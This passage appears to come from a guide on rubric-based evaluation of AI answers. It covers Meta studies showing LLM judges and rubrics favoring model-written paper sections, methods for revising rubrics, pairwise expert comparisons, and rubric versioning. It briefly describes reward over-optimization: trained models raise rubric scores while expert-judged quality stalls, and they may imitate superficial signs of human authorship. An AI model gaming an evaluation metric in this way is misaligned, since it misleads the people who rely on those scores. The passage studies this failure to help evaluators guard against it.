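Research at Meta suggests that this can badly distort a comparison. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the researchers removed sections from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. Judges using the same two models preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. With a standard rubric generated by GPT-5.6, the replacement scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to penalize human authors for deliberate omissions.

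Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes repairing the rubrics by revising them until they favor expert writing, training a model against them, and repeating until the revised rubrics no longer show a gap between expert and model writing. In a small trial, model-written sections initially outscored human ones by an average of 4.2 points, but after seven rounds of revision the human sections led by 2.76. In blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, researchers preferred the trained model's versions to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. The method worked less well for Wikipedia articles, on which the trained model scored 4.0 on a scale where human writing scored 10.

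This approach assumes the expert's text is better. The blind comparisons Novaknown describes were between the trained and untrained models, so they don't test that assumption. A rubric revised until human writing wins might also reward harmless signs of human authorship, which a model trained on it would learn to imitate. Even so, published authors have good reasons to leave things out, and a rubric that always favors broader coverage doesn't account for them.

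One common reply to the objection that checklists ignore the whole answer is to add a holistic criterion, such as "a tired parent could act on this after one reading". This catches confusing answers, but it breaks the rule that criteria be objective and brings back the judge's general impression, including any preference for length. Reporting this verdict separately is safer than giving it a large weight.

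Another reply is to hide some of the criteria. This makes it harder to write an answer just to satisfy the list, but it doesn't make a list of facts any better at measuring coherence.

The best way to check whether a rubric misses something is to have people compare whole answers without using it. In JudgmentBench, lawyers recovered the intended order of legal answers much better by choosing between them than by scoring them. Comparisons take expert time, so a developer might run them only on a sample. If people keep preferring answers with lower rubric scores, the rubric's author can read those pairs and look for a missing criterion. But polish can mislead people too, so their preference for an answer shouldn't excuse a prohibited claim in it.

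### When to revise a rubric

A rubric needs revision as soon as its facts change. If the NHS changed its advice on ibuprofen, R3 could penalize correct answers that same day. Recording each criterion's source and the date someone last checked it makes such changes easier to find.

Once every system meets a criterion, that criterion no longer helps rank them, but the rubric's author should keep it if it guards against a serious danger. New systems may also make errors nobody has seen before, so the author should keep reading samples of their answers.

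Training a model on a rubric can make the rubric a less reliable measure of quality sooner. When this happens, rubric scores keep rising while experts' opinions of the answers stop improving or get worse. To address this, Ye and Benton (2026) train against an automatic reward until the model starts to over-optimize it, then collect new expert judgments and update the reward before continuing.

Scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable. Adding a 5-point required fact about staying off school would lower Answer A's score from 28 ÷ 32 (0.875) to 28 ÷ 37 (0.76), even though the answer is the same. A developer should therefore number the versions, save the old answers and score them again after each revision.
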